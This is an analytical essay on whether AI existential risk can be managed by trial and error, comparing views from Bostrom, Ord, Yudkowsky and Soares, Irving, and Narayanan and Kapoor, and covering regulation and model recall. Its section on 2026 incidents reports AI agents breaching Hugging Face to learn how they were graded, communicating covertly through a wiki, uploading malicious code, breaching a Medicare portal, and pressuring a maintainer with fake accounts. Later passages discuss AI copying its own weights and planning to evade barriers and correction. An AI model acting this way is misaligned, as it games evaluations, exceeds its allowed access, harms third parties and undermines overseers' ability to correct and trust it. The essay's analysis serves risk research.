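Two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators pressurised a Comet's fuselage thousands of times in a water tank and found that the metal had cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers used these findings to change their designs, which made later passengers safer.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, because nobody can learn from an error that ends humanity. Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice* and adds that most of our safety institutions developed in response to disasters, so they are badly suited to a disaster that can happen only once. We would have to rely on theory where engineers normally rely on experience, and theory is often wrong. Ord illustrates this with two calculations about nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that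 the explosion would not set the atmosphere alight. Before a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they calculated a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. That mistake badly harmed people on nearby islands, but physicists survived to correct their theory, whereas a mistake of the same kind in the 1945 calculation could have killed everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into the time before any system could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. Researchers can test their methods repeatedly on the weaker systems, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs.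 *The Problem* (2024), published by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that an AI's attempt to escape from a laboratory can seem "kind of cute" today because the AI is nowhere near succeeding. He thinks much smarter systems with similarly strange drives would kill us as a side effect of pursuing those drives.

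Suppose engineers have to learn from ten serious failures before a technology is safe. If each failure has a 1% chance of being final, they have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, but if each has a 20% chance, that falls to about 11%.

Weaker AI systems come first and their failures do less damage, so engineers might learn most of what they need before any system could cause a final catastrophe. That helps only if the lessons still apply to much more capable systems. Suppose the first system able to cause a final catastrophe is safe if the lessons apply, and has a 50% chance of causing one if they don't. Someone who is 95% sure that the lessons will apply should put the risk at 2.5%, while someone who is only 50% sure should put it at 25%. Much of the disagreement about AI risk seems to be about how likely the lessons are to apply.

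The trial-and-error argument is a reason to think a catastrophe is more likely, because people can't use their usual method of preventing one. A careful estimate of expected harm would include that higher likelihood, so the argument gives no extra weight to permanence.

### Irving's essay

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. This rough estimate reflects researchers' disagreement about several basic questions, which Irving expects to last until it is too late to change course. Irving says that what we do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and calls for a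 pause in AI development now.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists the four skills that Irving thinks an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving says that companies deliberately train for very similar abilities, and that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts.

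Unresolved disputes don't by themselves justify putting the risk at 50%. Two people could agree that the same questions are open, yet one could put the risk at 5% and the other at 80%. But the case for acting early doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even 5% would be an enormous risk.

The essay's main claim might also seem to weaken the case for a pause. Waiting is valuable when people learn something useful in the meantime, and Irving doubts that they will settle the important disputes in time. But they could probably learn from research even if they can't safely learn from building more capable systems. According to Tom Reed's summary of an August 2026 interview, Irving thinks companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Irving wants companies to slow down while researchers pursue a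 much wider range of theoretical and experimental work. If that research had little chance of success, a pause would mainly delay the risk.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known opposing view is that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. By calling AI normal, they don't mean that it will be unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

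Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on how slowly technologies spread. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. Each step takes time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. If they are right, workers and voters will have more time to notice and resist a gradual loss of influence, including the kind that could end in permanent disempowerment.

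Slow adoption gives much less protection against deliberate attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Against misuse they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and released repairs faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that anyone can download have also searched for security flaws for years on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar efforts for hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological attacks, they favour controls on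 later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because someone with instructions from an AI system would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

They regard restricting access to AI as a brittle defence because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions could fail suddenly and leave society unprepared. To keep them working, governments would need more and more control over what people may build and publish, and would probably seek the same control over the next powerful technology. The restrictions could then lead to a lasting expansion of government power, which is one of the irreversible harms of precaution.

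Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, makes a related case for learning through gradual release. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs it, developers will build superintelligence in stages, starting with systems as smart as a cat and adding guardrails as they work upwards. An AI assistant at least as capable as an attacker's system could also protect each person from manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email.

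History seems to support this optimism. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists upheavals from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and finds that societies eventually absorbed all of them into new institutions. However, nobody could have compiled this list if any of the upheavals had been final, so the record would look much the same even if some had come close. Makrehchi also expects AI's typical effects to be governable but says its extreme risks might not be, and describes runaway automation and weaponised AI as "one-way doors".

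That distinction matters because Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome. Someone could accept their forecast and still think there was a 5% chance of something much worse, which would dominate a calculation of expected harm. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. This objection seems right, since carbon dioxide accumulated gradually and people still can't easily remove it.

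In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The two sides may therefore agree about most uses of AI in the coming decade. They disagree about how likely a discontinuity is and how much people should give up to prepare for it. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, whereas Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years.

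### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes this and several other cases. Some agents used an old wiki to communicate when they weren't supposed to, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October.

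One of OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Kapoor and Narayanan see some truth in two opposed reactions to the Hugging Face breach. Many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while many security specialists see companies that neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control, which limit what agents can do, whatever their goals, would have prevented the breach. But they say controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs much more investment.

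They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first admission matters most here because, if agents can break out during an evaluation, the first trial of a dangerous system takes place before its release, and releasing it gradually may be too late to help.

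On the other hand, they think the incidents support their claim that AI's dangers appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged tens of thousands of messages, which let investigators follow what they were doing. The public reaction was fierce, and OpenAI changed its practices, which is how learning from failure should work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security for the company's research environments and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

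It is much less clear what these incidents show about an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to one into four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a dangerous process must have real effects, the effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, and the resulting catastrophe must leave people unable to recover. The Medicare breach is evidence that agents can take harmful actions outside a test, but it provides little evidence about the later steps. So it would be a mistake to treat the incidents as small versions of extinction.

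AI failures so far offer little reassurance just because people repaired the damage. Optimists, who expect safety to improve by trial and error, and pessimists, who fear a final failure later, both predicted small, clumsy failures from today's systems. Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely, and that such failures had a 90% chance of occurring if the optimists are right and an 80% chance if the pessimists are. Seeing the failures should raise that person's confidence in the optimists from 50% to only about 53%.

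Other evidence could better separate the two views. It would be encouraging if repairs made for one model kept working on its more capable successors and if companies found breaches sooner, but worrying if agents got better at hiding their actions faster than monitors got better at finding them. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks is encouraging, but the more frequent mentions of testing make it harder to interpret, because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching.

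OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally they would produce a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind other dangerous industries use. But the company acknowledges that it is hard to make these as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That is a reason to doubt that lessons from one model will always apply to the next.

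### Recalling models and weights

Most people use the best AI models through the internet. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls or rents, and users send requests to those computers. To withdraw the model, the developer only has to stop answering the requests.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn and that the withdrawal can be reversed, but not that anyone could withdraw a system that hospitals and power grids depended on, or one that was trying to prevent its own withdrawal.

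Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards. The developer can't delete these copies, even if it deletes the original file.

| What has happened | Who can withdraw the model | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A developer offers a hosted model | The developer, or a government with power over it | Whatever users have already made or learned with it |
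| A developer publishes the weights | Nobody | Every downloaded copy |
| Someone steals the weights | Nobody, unless the police find every copy | Any copies the police miss |
| An AI agent copies its own weights to other computers | Nobody, unless investigators find every copy | Any copies investigators miss, which the agent may be hiding |

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in a way that offering a hosted model isn't, but the harm may still be correctable. If a published model helps criminals find flaws in software, programmers can use the same model to find and repair those flaws, and after a few years it may be of little use to attackers. This is why Kapoor and Narayanan strongly emphasize resilience. Their reasoning fails only for a model that could do permanent damage before people had built the defences.

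Hosting a model also gives people less control than it seems to, because others can build something similar. Kapoor and Narayanan say that models with published weights are only months behind the best hosted ones. Suppose a new hosted model can attack hospital computers, and an equally capable model with published weights will appear in six months. If the developer withdraws its model at once and hospitals need four months to protect themselves, they will be ready two months early. If they need a year, withdrawal only delays the problem. The ability to recall a model is most valuable when people use the extra time to prepare.

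### Irreversibility in rules and company policy

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible to count. It also has to be serious, whereas the Rio Declaration covered damage that was either serious or irreversible. A power cut that engineers repaired within a week might not qualify, unless it also caused a death.

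The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two days if it irreversibly disrupts infrastructure. This makes sense for incidents that leave regulators able to respond. After extinction, no one would be left to file a report, so a reporting duty helps with the worst outcomes only if smaller incidents come first.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to look for large-scale risks before anything goes wrong. They must always consider loss of control over AI. When they look for other risks, they should consider, among other features, whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The code also gives developers five days to report serious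 security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, uses irreversibility more precisely, as part of a test for which capabilities to track closely. Under the April 2025 version, the harm a capability could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The last condition follows the logic of the trial-and-error argument. A company can watch for and respond to harm that builds up slowly and can be repaired, but if harm is sudden or beyond repair, the safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Because the condition treats sudden and irremediable harm alike, it doesn't imply that permanence is bad in itself.

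The framework has two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. The company's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. Companies can change such policies after a mistake, but they can also weaken them without outside approval.

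These rules use permanence to determine which harms to report quickly or prevent in advance, but none of them gives permanence extra weight. Someone who cared only about expected harm could endorse them all.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They add that even perfectly aligned AI might escape our control, because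 "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

This comes much closer to giving permanence extra weight. A perfectly aligned system would, by assumption, pursue the goals its builders intended, so handing it control might carry very little expected harm, yet Altman and Brockman would still refuse. They may doubt that anyone could confirm the alignment was perfect, in which case they are still concerned with expected harm. But their words also fit the view that later people are entitled to run their own affairs, even if the system would run them well.

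Raising capability limits in small steps should make lessons from one system more likely to apply to the next. The proposal depends on rivals agreeing to it and on someone being able to measure whether a system has reached a limit. A test of general ability wouldn't directly measure whether people could still shut a system down. A limit keeps people able to correct mistakes only if it comes before the level of capability at which they could no longer shut the system down, and nobody knows what that level is.

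### Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens also threaten catastrophes from which people might not recover, so the trial-and-error argument applies to them too. Nobody could learn much from an all-out nuclear war if too few people survived it. The table compares the three technologies.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
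| What limits production | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Materials, equipment and practical skill | Chips and electricity for training, but very little for copying |
| How it spreads | Governments build each weapon separately | People infect one another | People, or perhaps AI agents, copy files |
| Can anyone recall it? | Governments can dismantle the weapons | No, though vaccines and immunity may end an outbreak | Only while its developer keeps the weights secure |
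| Can it get around countermeasures? | Not by itself | Through mutation, without planning | Possibly by planning |
| Could it run a society? | No | No | Possibly |

Several of these differences are matters of degree. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rival states can match the best models within months. This is true of copying or catching up with existing models, but training a new frontier model takes data centres that are hard to hide, which gives governments some physical control over who builds the first superintelligence. Makrehchi thinks AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in how fast it spreads. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) emphasises that AI has far more uses and that private companies have led its development, whereas governments first developed nuclear weapons and the internet.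 These differences make AI harder to govern, but vaccines and aircraft also have many private makers.

The technologies can also combine. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, warn that AI could speed up biotechnology and so make dangerous pathogens easier to create. An AI catastrophe might therefore be a pandemic. AI would then have made an existing danger more likely, which is again a difference of degree.

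An AI system that could plan against correction would differ in kind from ordinary risky technology. A bomb doesn't resist being dismantled. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, but it can't foresee the vaccine or deceive the people developing it. A sufficiently capable AI system might do both. Engineers normally protect people with several barriers. If each of four barriers has a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all four will fail only once in 10,000 times. But an AI system planning to get past them could wait until all four were weak, or disable one to help it past the next, so multiplying the probabilities could understate the risk. Human attackers plan too, but other people can usually match their abilities, whereas a superintelligence might have no equal.

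People disagree about whether this difference exists yet. The agents of 2026 coordinated with one another and got around restrictions, but they left tens of thousands of messages behind. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the concern comes from several properties of AI in combination, and that no single property, such as autonomy or speed, establishes an existential danger. So the difference in kind probably applies more to the systems companies are trying to build than to those they have already released.

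AI might also govern people, which neither of the other technologies could do. Someone could therefore use it to make a regime permanent without killing anyone.

The kind of catastrophe affects which arguments for giving irreversibility extra weight apply. Suppose a government faces two gambles with the same expected harm, one on a pathogen that might kill everyone and one on an AI system that might rule everyone forever. The right to an open future and the claim to redress count mainly against the AI gamble, while the argument that humanity is irreplaceable counts mainly against the pathogen gamble.
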